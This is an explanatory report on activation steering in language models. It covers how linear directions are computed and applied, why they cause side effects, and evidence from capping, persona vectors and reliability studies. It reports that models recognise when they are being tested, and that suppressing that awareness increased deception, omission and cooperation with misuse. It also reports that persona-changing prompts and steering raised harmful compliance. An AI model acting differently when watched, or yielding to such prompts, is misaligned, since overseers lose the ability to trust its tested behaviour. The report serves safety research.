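# When Linear Directions Cause Collateral Damage in Language Models, and How to Check

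## What a linear direction is and what its use can damage

A linear direction in a large language model is a vector in the space of its internal activations that stands for a concept, a trait or a behaviour, such as flattery, formality or the refusal of a request. Developers read directions to monitor a model, and add, remove or limit them to change what it writes without retraining it. The technique takes little compute but is not very precise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a direction in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) pushed three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, toward one behaviour at a time and scored the output on 67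 behaviours. In these models, between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant link.

The target behaviour is the one a developer means to change. Any other change is a side effect, and it counts as collateral damage when it is harmful for the purpose at hand. For example, a model steered toward brevity might stop greeting its users, which few would mind, but it would be collateral damage if the model stopped warning them about drug interactions.

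### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3). A token's numbers at a given layer are its activations there. A list of d numbers can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space, so it has a length, and any two such lists have an angle between them.

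*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers fit together. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so the activations at any depth equal the token's starting vector plus everything earlier parts have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

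Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A developer who adds a vector at a middle layer can therefore change the final output, but the vector also reaches every other later computation that uses the stream. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred neurons for every dimension.

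### From a contrast set to a direction

Using directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state it in terms of features, roughly the properties of the input that a network represents. Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

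If a concept has a direction, a comparison of activations with and without the concept should bring it out. The usual recipe is the difference in means:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and the two groups of examples form the contrast set. Panickssery and colleagues built their contrast set from two-option questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activations at the letter, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences over the set. Both examples in a pair contain the same question, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out.

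The averaging preserves any systematic difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. In the Llama 2 Chat models that Panickssery and colleagues studied, the activations always separated by answer letter (A or B), and in a good dataset they also separated by behaviour. If "A" had been the flattering answer more often than "B", the flattery direction would have included some preference for the letter A.

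A direction computed from a broader contrast includes more traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as themselves and as characters from a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the default Assistant. In Qwen, the resulting axis lines up with traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" and points away from "enigmatic" and "dramatic", so steering along it pushes on all of these traits at once.

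### Four uses of a direction

The formulas below assume that v has length 1. The dot product v·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, which gives the component of h along v.

| Use | Formula | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a probe | P(concept) = σ(w·h) | None |
| Steering | h′ = h + αv | Adds the same vector to every input |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (v·h)v | Sets the component along v to zero |
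| Capping, with a floor τ | h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v | Raises the component to τ if it lies below τ |

A probe is a linear classifier. The probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) learns weights w from labelled examples, and the function σ converts the weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights form a direction that developers sometimes use to steer the model.

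In steering, α is the strength, and its units differ from paper to paper, so the same α in two studies may not mean equally strong steering. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference in means by α. Ong and colleagues first scale the direction to length 1 and then rescale it for the layer.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes ablation as dividing the difference in means by its length to get a unit vector, then subtracting the activations' component along that vector. This sets the component to zero, which may not be its usual value. One method in *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, therefore moves the component toward its average on examples without the concept.

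Capping comes from Lu and colleagues. Despite the name, their version sets a floor; replacing min with max in the formula gives a ceiling. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. They had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect (eight in Qwen 3 32B, sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B). The right threshold depends on the data used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

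### Why overlap causes side effects

Suppose that a later layer picks up some other feature by computing f·h, where f is that feature's direction. Steering replaces h by h + αv, and the reading becomes

f·(h + αv) = f·h + α(f·v)

Adding αv changes the other reading by α(f·v). Ablation subtracts (v·h)v, so it changes the same reading by −(v·h)(f·v). In both cases the side effect is proportional to the overlap f·v, which equals the cosine of the angle between f and v when both have length 1. When the vectors are at right angles, the overlap and this side effect are both zero.

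In a three-dimensional example, v = (1, 0, 0), f = (0.3, 0.954, 0) and h = (2, 1, 0). The overlap f·v is 0.3, and the reading along f starts at 0.6 + 0.954 = 1.554. Steering along v at strength 4 changes h to (6, 1, 0) and raises the reading by 1.2, to 2.754. Ablating v changes h to (0, 1, 0) and lowers the reading by 0.6, to 0.954. A floor of τ = 3 would raise the component along v from 2 to 3 and the reading along f by 0.3. A floor of τ = 1 would change nothing, because the component along v is already above it.

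The side effects of the three interventions therefore differ across inputs. Steering shifts the other reading by the same amount on every input, even when the target concept is absent. The shift from ablation grows with the amount of v already present. Capping doesn't change activations that are already on the allowed side of its threshold, which is the main reason to expect it to be gentler. A probe doesn't change the model, but overlap can still cause a false alarm, because another feature present at level x raises the reading along v by x(f·v), which may be enough to trigger the probe if x is high.

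All this holds only at the point of intervention. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream deeply linear, but the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that this linearity is less useful than it seems. Adding a vector v at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Those layers apply nonlinear functions, so their contributions change in ways that no simple function of v describes, and the overlap formula is therefore a first-order estimate.

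One of those nonlinear steps rescales the activation vector to a standard size as it passes through a layer. This can weaken even a feature that doesn't overlap with v, such as a third feature in the example along g = (0, 1, 0), at a right angle to v. Steering leaves its raw reading at 1 but increases the length of h from 2.24 to 6.08. After division by the length, the reading falls from 0.45 to 0.16, a loss of nearly two thirds. Large steering strengths should therefore do broad harm, and Panickssery and colleagues did find that the quality of open-ended text declined at larger multipliers, so they restricted the range.

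Researchers can separate this general disturbance from the effect of a particular direction by steering with random vectors. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matching length as its control. Ong and colleagues kept steering strengths within a range that left the text intact. In their experiments, random directions moved the judged scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect of a real direction was 0.20 to 0.25. At moderate strengths, then, most of the damage depends on which way the vector points, but the cosine between two directions predicted it poorly in the same experiments.

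### Superposition, a hypothesis about why features overlap

A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a non-zero dot product between two feature directions.

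Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks trained on artificial data, with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by about 0.31, almost the same as in the worked example.

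The network can use overlapping directions because sparse features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that sparse activity can keep typical interference small even where directions overlap. Steering removes some of that protection because it adds v at token after token, whether or not the text involves the concept.

It is uncertain how far the toy result carries over to language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report strong superposition in four families of open models, but their fit treats each token as one feature, and tokens are a stand-in for the concepts that developers steer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would explain why some neurons respond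 to several unrelated things, but this could have another cause.

Lack of room may not be the main reason directions overlap. According to Liu and colleagues, squared overlap shrinks in inverse proportion to the dimension. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016, so steering along one at strength 4 would move the reading along the other by only about 0.06. An overlap of 0.3 in a space that large is unlikely to arise by chance from fitting many directions into it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that small networks arrange features according to which ones tend to occur together, and make constructive use of the overlap. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, that language models use alignment between directions to encode how concepts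 relate. If that is right, steering is most likely to affect behaviours closely related to the target, and some of the overlap is part of how the model represents the concept.

### General, control and robust selectivity

Selectivity is the extent to which an intervention changes only its target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls this specificity and divides it into three kinds. For example, a model might needlessly refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request mentions a knife. The developer steers the model to answer such requests but wants it to keep refusing dangerous ones.

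General selectivity concerns abilities unrelated to refusal. The steered model should still write fluently, do arithmetic and explain why people need water. Control selectivity concerns closely related behaviour, here justified refusals. The model should still decline to help build a bomb. Robust selectivity concerns whether those justified refusals hold up under unusual or hostile inputs, such as a dangerous request disguised to get past the model. Each is the difference between the steered model's score and the original model's score on the same test. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, steering largely kept general and control selectivity but lost robust selectivity.

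Siu and colleagues use a different word, entanglement, for unintended change on any safety-related measure other than the target. Their score is the root mean square of these changes, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. A high score shows that side effects are large, but readers have to check the separate results to see which side effects are damage.

### Three views of how serious the damage is

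Some researchers think a direction is selective enough for practical use if its layer, strength and threshold are well chosen, and their best example is the capping experiments of Lu and colleagues. Others consider steering too unreliable for deployed models, because a method that works on one model or kind of input can fail or do harm on another. A third group agrees that the damage is real but sees it as an engineering problem, to be solved by reshaping the direction or by applying it only when a test shows it is needed.

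## The case that a well-tuned direction is selective enough

Researchers who consider directions selective enough accept that steering can ruin a model's output. They attribute this mainly to steering too strongly, at the wrong layer or on tokens that did not need it, and think a developer can search for settings that avoid it. The overlap formula partly supports this view. If side effects grow as α(f·v), halving the strength halves them, but it also halves the push on the target. Reducing the strength therefore helps only if some setting changes the target behaviour enough to be useful while changing everything else too little to matter. Developers can find out whether such a setting exists only by measuring both effects.

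### Capping along the Assistant Axis

The best evidence that a well-tuned direction can be selective enough comes from the capping experiments of Lu and colleagues. They wanted to stop persona drift, in which a model moves away from its usual Assistant character and starts to behave badly. The models they studied, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time when harmful questions came on their own, and 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time when the prompt also tried to change the model's persona. The models also drifted in conversations about emotional troubles or about the model's own nature, even when the user had no hostile intent.

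The axis runs from the average of the roles to the default Assistant. To collect the activations, Lu and colleagues asked the model 240 questions under five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role, and gathered another 1,200 in the default character. A second language model rated how fully each answer stayed in the role, and only the fully played roles counted toward the axis. They computed the axis separately at every layer. As a check, they also computed the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, without using the default character. This direction was roughly the same as the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models.

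They chose the floor and the layers for capping by trial, in Qwen and Llama only. They recorded the component along the axis for 912,000 answers and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. They then tried capping blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths, with widths of 4, 8 or 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. They scored the settings on 1,100 persona-based prompts and on samples from four capability benchmarks: IFEval (541 problems on following instructions), MMLU Pro (1,400 general knowledge questions), GSM8k (1,000 maths problems) and EQ-Bench (171 problems on emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills.

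The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, both with the floor at the 25th percentile. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60 per cent, and Lu and colleagues report no loss in benchmark performance. Some settings slightly raised a few scores. After a 60 per cent cut from the baselines above, the models would still answer roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the persona-based prompts harmfully, so the experiment is stronger evidence that capping is selective than that it is enough to prevent harmful answers.

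The finding of no loss is also somewhat uncertain, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same prompts and benchmarks whose scores they report, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are. They then checked those settings on a few replayed conversations, but not on a new benchmark. In the replays, the capped Qwen stopped endorsing a user's delusions, and the capped Llama recognised suicidal thoughts that the uncapped model had encouraged. Small differences in the benchmark scores are also hard to interpret, because in a related experiment changing only the inference software lowered scores by 2 to 3 per cent.

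A bigger gap is that three of the four benchmarks consist of bounded tasks that are closer to coding than to the conversations where the cap makes its largest corrections. Coding conversations kept the models near their Assistant range, while therapy-like conversations, philosophical conversations and requests for a particular creative voice moved them away from it, so the cap has more to correct there. None of the benchmarks measures whether a capped model can still write a convincing villain, the kind of ability that a cap on this axis seems most likely to weaken.

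### Persona vectors, after training and during it

Lu and colleagues built on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced directions for single traits such as hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, has the model answer questions under five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each answer, take the difference in means for each pair, and average the five differences. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they use the vector from layer 20 of 28, where steering worked best in a sweep.

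A developer can subtract the vector while the finished model runs. The alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the training examples, and if the added vector already pushes the output toward hallucination, for example, the weights don't need to shift as far in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training, which also removes its push toward hallucination.

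Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods on a task where side effects were likely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after the model's training data ended, with each fact rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but the model also became more likely to make things up. They then used steering to bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training required a strength of 2.0 and left accuracy on the new facts at 37 per cent, while steering during training required 1.25 and left it at 79 per cent. Steering after training also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while steering during training preserved them.

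For the same reduction in hallucination, one method lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points and the other by 14. Chen and Arditi had predicted that learning new facts would make the model hallucinate more, because new facts and hallucinations both lie outside what the model originally learned to produce. This similarity might also explain the lost accuracy, since a vector that counteracts hallucination at run time would plausibly counteract recently learned facts too. If so, the loss came from how the model represents the two, and a better choice of strength alone would not have removed it. Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, where there was no bad trait to prevent, and MMLU scores barely changed.

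Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted persona vectors at a single layer in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. This pushed the traits below 6 per cent while coherence stayed above 89 per cent, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40 per cent at the highest strength. They steered the original models rather than fine-tuned ones, so the results aren't directly comparable with Chen and Arditi's. Still, some of the damage from steering after training may come from editing every layer at once.

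### Tools for choosing the dose

The basic tool for tuning a direction is a sweep, in which the developer computes a direction at each candidate layer and steers at several strengths. For each setting, the developer measures the target behaviour and some of the model's other behaviour, using questions that weren't used to compute the direction. The developer then discards any setting that another beats on both measures. The remaining settings form a Pareto frontier, along which any further gain on the target worsens something else, and the developer has to decide how much damage to accept.

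A sweep should include strengths beyond the useful range to find where the damage begins. The main experiments in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) use strengths up to 0.2 in either direction, but the MMLU tests continue to 0.4 to find the onset of capability loss. There may not be much room to tune in larger models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports that the usable range narrowed as models got larger, in experiments that steered against facts the models had learned. The author suspects that steering against a clear, known fact may do more harm than steering against a vaguer belief, so the pattern may not hold for other targets. Capping did work in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it only sets a floor, which is a gentler intervention than a constant push.

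Running full benchmarks at every point of a sweep is expensive. A KL filter offers a cheaper first test. The developer gives the original and the steered model the same ordinary instructions and compares the probabilities that each assigns to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence puts a number on the difference:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, q(t) is the steered model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The developer averages it over the instructions and discards any setting whose average exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.1.

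A divergence cut-off of 0.1 still permits a noticeable change in a single prediction. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If steering changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.09 and the setting passes. If it changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18 and the setting fails. Averaging can also hide a rare but severe change. If 99 instructions have a divergence of 0.02 and one has a divergence of 5, the mean is only 0.07. The filter is good at detecting general disturbance, and removing it allows stronger settings, along with whatever else they change. But it can't detect a change that occurs only on prompts outside its sample, and a sample of ordinary instructions contains few harmful requests.

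Norm-preserving rotation deals with a different problem. Adding a vector changes both the angle between the activations and v and the length of the activation vector (its norm), so a single strength controls two things at once. Rotation changes only the angle. Let r be the length of h, let e be the part of h at right angles to v, rescaled to length 1, and let γ be the cosine that the developer wants between the activations and v. Then

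h′ = r( γv + √(1 − γ²) e )

The developer measures the activation vector's length, separates out the part perpendicular to v, combines that part's direction with v in the chosen proportion, and rescales the result to the original length. Every token's activation vector ends up at the same angle to v. By comparison, adding v with a fixed coefficient α turns a short activation vector much further than a long one.

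In the earlier example, steering at strength 4 changed h from (2, 1, 0) to (6, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.986 with v and a length of 6.08. Rotating h to the same cosine instead gives (2.21, 0.37, 0). This keeps the original length of 2.24 but shrinks the unrelated second component to 0.37, whereas addition left it at 1. Once the next layer rescales its input to a standard size, the two vectors become identical, so rotation protects the unrelated feature there no better than addition does.

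Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether keeping an activation's length fixed works in practice. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as those trained on the raw activations, while probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. So the concepts are encoded in the angle, as supporters of rotation had assumed.

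The vector's length still affected output quality. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that reach the same angle, one restoring the original length and the other letting it grow. At high strengths, restoring the length often lowered MMLU scores more and raised perplexity more, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They then held the angle fixed and multiplied the length by a factor β. With a target cosine of 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered tasks varied by no more than about 2.5 points. They suspect that when the steered concept takes up more of a fixed-length vector, less room is left for other information, much as the second component shrank in the example.

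They advise treating angle and length as two settings and tuning each separately. How far to increase the length is still open, because the best value, 1.2, was also the largest they tried. They also steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. A target cosine of 0.7 is very strong steering, and restoring the original length after ordinary addition made little difference, so a developer who adds a small vector may gain little from either refinement.

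The last setting is which tokens to edit. Panickssery and colleagues steer only the positions after the user's prompt, so the model processes the question normally. Lu and colleagues cap activations at every token. The first token may need an exception. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Llama and Qwen models the length of its activation follows a different distribution from that of later tokens, so the same addition turns it by a different amount. Tang and colleagues cite work by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) in which the effects of steering varied substantially with both token position and layer, which is a reason to include positions in the sweep. Editing fewer tokens does not fully contain the change, because later tokens attend to the edited ones. Conditional steering narrows the edit further by applying it only to inputs that seem to need it.

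### What intact benchmark scores leave out

A sweep can avoid only the damage that the developer measures. MMLU, perplexity and a KL filter on ordinary prompts all measure general selectivity, and a model can pass all three even if its refusals have changed. Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes refusals. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method partly because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination, added the matching vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3, and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

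| Model | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench), strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination trait at strength 3 | MMLU range, both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

The middle two columns are for the hallucination vector. Compliance with harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 points, far more than the trait the vector was meant to prevent. Tang and colleagues report that MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any one sweep. The wider range for Llama presumably reflects a difference between its two fine-tuned versions. A developer who measured only MMLU and the trait would have missed the drop in compliance, which was the largest effect in the experiment.

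In this case the unplanned effect made the models safer. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data appears to have weakened refusals badly, and some of the safety gain probably came from the vector offsetting that weakening. Each result comes from a single training run. The unplanned effect doesn't always improve safety, however. Sycophancy steering in Llama raised compliance on HarmBench from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent but lowered it on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests, from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent, while compliance on HarmBench ended where it started.

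Defenders of tuning can reasonably reply that the sweep should include refusal tests, preferably several. These tests would have exposed the problem but not necessarily solved it. Most of the change in refusals from the hallucination vector came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination trait was still above 96 per cent in every model. For this vector in these models, choosing a smaller strength could not have produced the intended effect without the side effect.

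The objection applies less to capping on the Assistant Axis, because Lu and colleagues directly measured harmful answers under hostile prompts as well as general ability. Their evidence covers some of what robust selectivity requires, but only for one family of hostile prompts. Their benchmarks also don't test control selectivity, such as whether the capped models refuse harmless requests more often.

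### Developers' own use of steering

In pre-release testing, Anthropic's researchers use steering to suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They do this because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The practice goes back at least to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Hua discussed that model's steering experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform* the week it was released.

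Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes these experiments, which included automated audits of the steered model, tests of deception, sycophancy and misbehaviour in agentic tasks, and a test of biology knowledge. The main result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic repeated the experiment with three contrastive vectors that it had also used on Claude Mythos Preview. Steering increased deception and the omission of important information slightly more than it had in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

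Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, which the experiment was designed to find out. Or it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. In that case, the vector removed a working safeguard, and the extra misbehaviour is collateral damage from the steering. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to test which reading is right. Until someone does, uncertainty about the vector's selectivity limits what the experiment can establish about the model.

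Newer cards have not settled the matter. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Judging by readings of the model's internal states, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

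Anthropic has released a steered model to the public at least once. For 24 hours in May 2024 it offered Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. This was a research demonstration whose appeal was the distortion, and the experiments on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were part of testing, so neither is evidence that a developer relies on steering to correct a lasting product. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, some of them Anthropic researchers, still listed putting capping into production as an open challenge.

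## The case that steering is too unreliable for deployed models

A deployed model has to behave acceptably on inputs its developer has never seen, but a sweep shows only that a setting worked on the inputs tested. Sceptics accept that steering sometimes works, but object that a good average can hide many failures on individual inputs, that a vector from a narrow task can change how a model handles unrelated requests, and that an ordinary instruction often achieves the same effect with less harm to the text.

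These objections need separate tests, because a vector that barely changes the behaviour it targets is unreliable but may not damage anything. Some of the harm that sceptics attribute to steering also occurs with prompting or fine-tuning, so giving up linear directions would not prevent it.

### Effects that vary by input

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on how steering affects single inputs. It tests the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. Earlier work had mostly reported the average effect over a dataset, but Tan and colleagues also measured the effect on each question.

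A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For each question, the researchers calculated

m(α) = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. They call the slope of this line the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the model toward the behaviour, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model away.

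Suppose that at steering strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the gap m is 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on one question, and 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 on another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector works weakly and miss that it fails on half the questions.

Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes, including negative ones, for every behaviour they tested. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the questions. For some behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, the questions fell into two clusters, and sometimes one whole cluster had negative slopes. Other behaviours hardly responded to steering at all. A negative slope doesn't always change the model's answer, because the gap between the two possible answers can shrink without reversing. But a developer steering a model away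 from flattery would still want to know if the vector makes flattery more likely for some users.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had balanced their contrast sets so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. The vectors still often worked better when that answer had a particular letter or wording, which differed between datasets. These biases matter less for a deployed model that writes ordinary replies, since it doesn't choose between lettered answers. But in many datasets, most of the variation remained after the researchers had accounted for letters and wording.

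Developers also apply vectors under prompts other than the ones they used to compute them. Tan and colleagues tested this by computing vectors under a plain prompt and applying them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This weakens the sceptics' case somewhat, because a developer can find many of the bad vectors with a modest test. But vectors carried over better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, and developers often steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

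In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these behaviour datasets to look for the cause of the unreliability. Braun found two properties of the contrast set that predict how reliably its steering vector will work.

A steering vector is the average of the differences within pairs, and Braun found that steering was more reliable when those differences had higher cosines with the vector. For example, if the differences within two pairs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the steering vector is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the steering vector is still (1, 0), but the cosines are only 0.45, so the vector describes neither pair well.

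Steering was also more reliable for behaviours where the vector separated the two groups of activations better. Braun measured this separation by projecting the activations onto the line between the two group means and calculating how far apart the groups lay along it.

Braun compared seven kinds of prompt for the contrast set and found that they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun attributes this to the model representing some behaviours in a way that no single direction approximates well. If so, adjusting the strength or writing a better contrast set will not make steering reliable for those behaviours, and this part of the sceptics' case applies only to linear directions. The evidence comes from testing one small model, released in 2023, on multiple-choice questions.

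Both of Braun's measurements and nearly all of Tan and colleagues' results concern whether a vector changes its target. Neither work measures what else the vector changes. Uneven effects can still lead to collateral damage if the developer raises the strength to make up for them. Suppose a vector moves one input by 1 point per unit of strength and another by 0.2, and the developer wants both to move by at least 1 point. This takes a strength of 5, which moves the first input by 5 points. Under the overlap formula α(f·v), every overlapping feature also shifts five times as much as it would at a strength of 1, which was enough for the first input.

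### Effects that vary by model

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from 14 families. The researchers who introduced each method had tried it on only a few models. In the larger test, results varied widely, with many models showing no improvement and some getting worse. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the methods are flawed.

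All three methods differ from the trait steering that this report mainly covers. DoLa compares the predictions available at different layers of a model to favour factual answers, and doesn't add a concept direction. Function vectors and task vectors condense a few worked examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, into activations that replace the examples. The results are a good reason to distrust any method that researchers have tried on only a few models, but they don't show how often a difference-in-means vector for a trait would fail.

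For such vectors, Tan and colleagues found that how well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too. They tested only two models, so they could not have seen the kind of spread that Da Silva and colleagues found across 14 families. Lu and colleagues also tuned their capping settings for only two models, and each model needed different layers.

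### Narrow steering with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can also cause it, without changing the model's weights.

The steering vectors came from comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on 6,000 programming requests with insecure code as the answers. Both versions processed the same requests without the answers, and the vectors were the mean differences between their activations at several layers. These vectors were then added to the original model's activations while it read each test prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

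The two benchmarks of harmful requests were StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts). The table gives the percentage of replies that were both harmful and coherent, with StrongREJECT first.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
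| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
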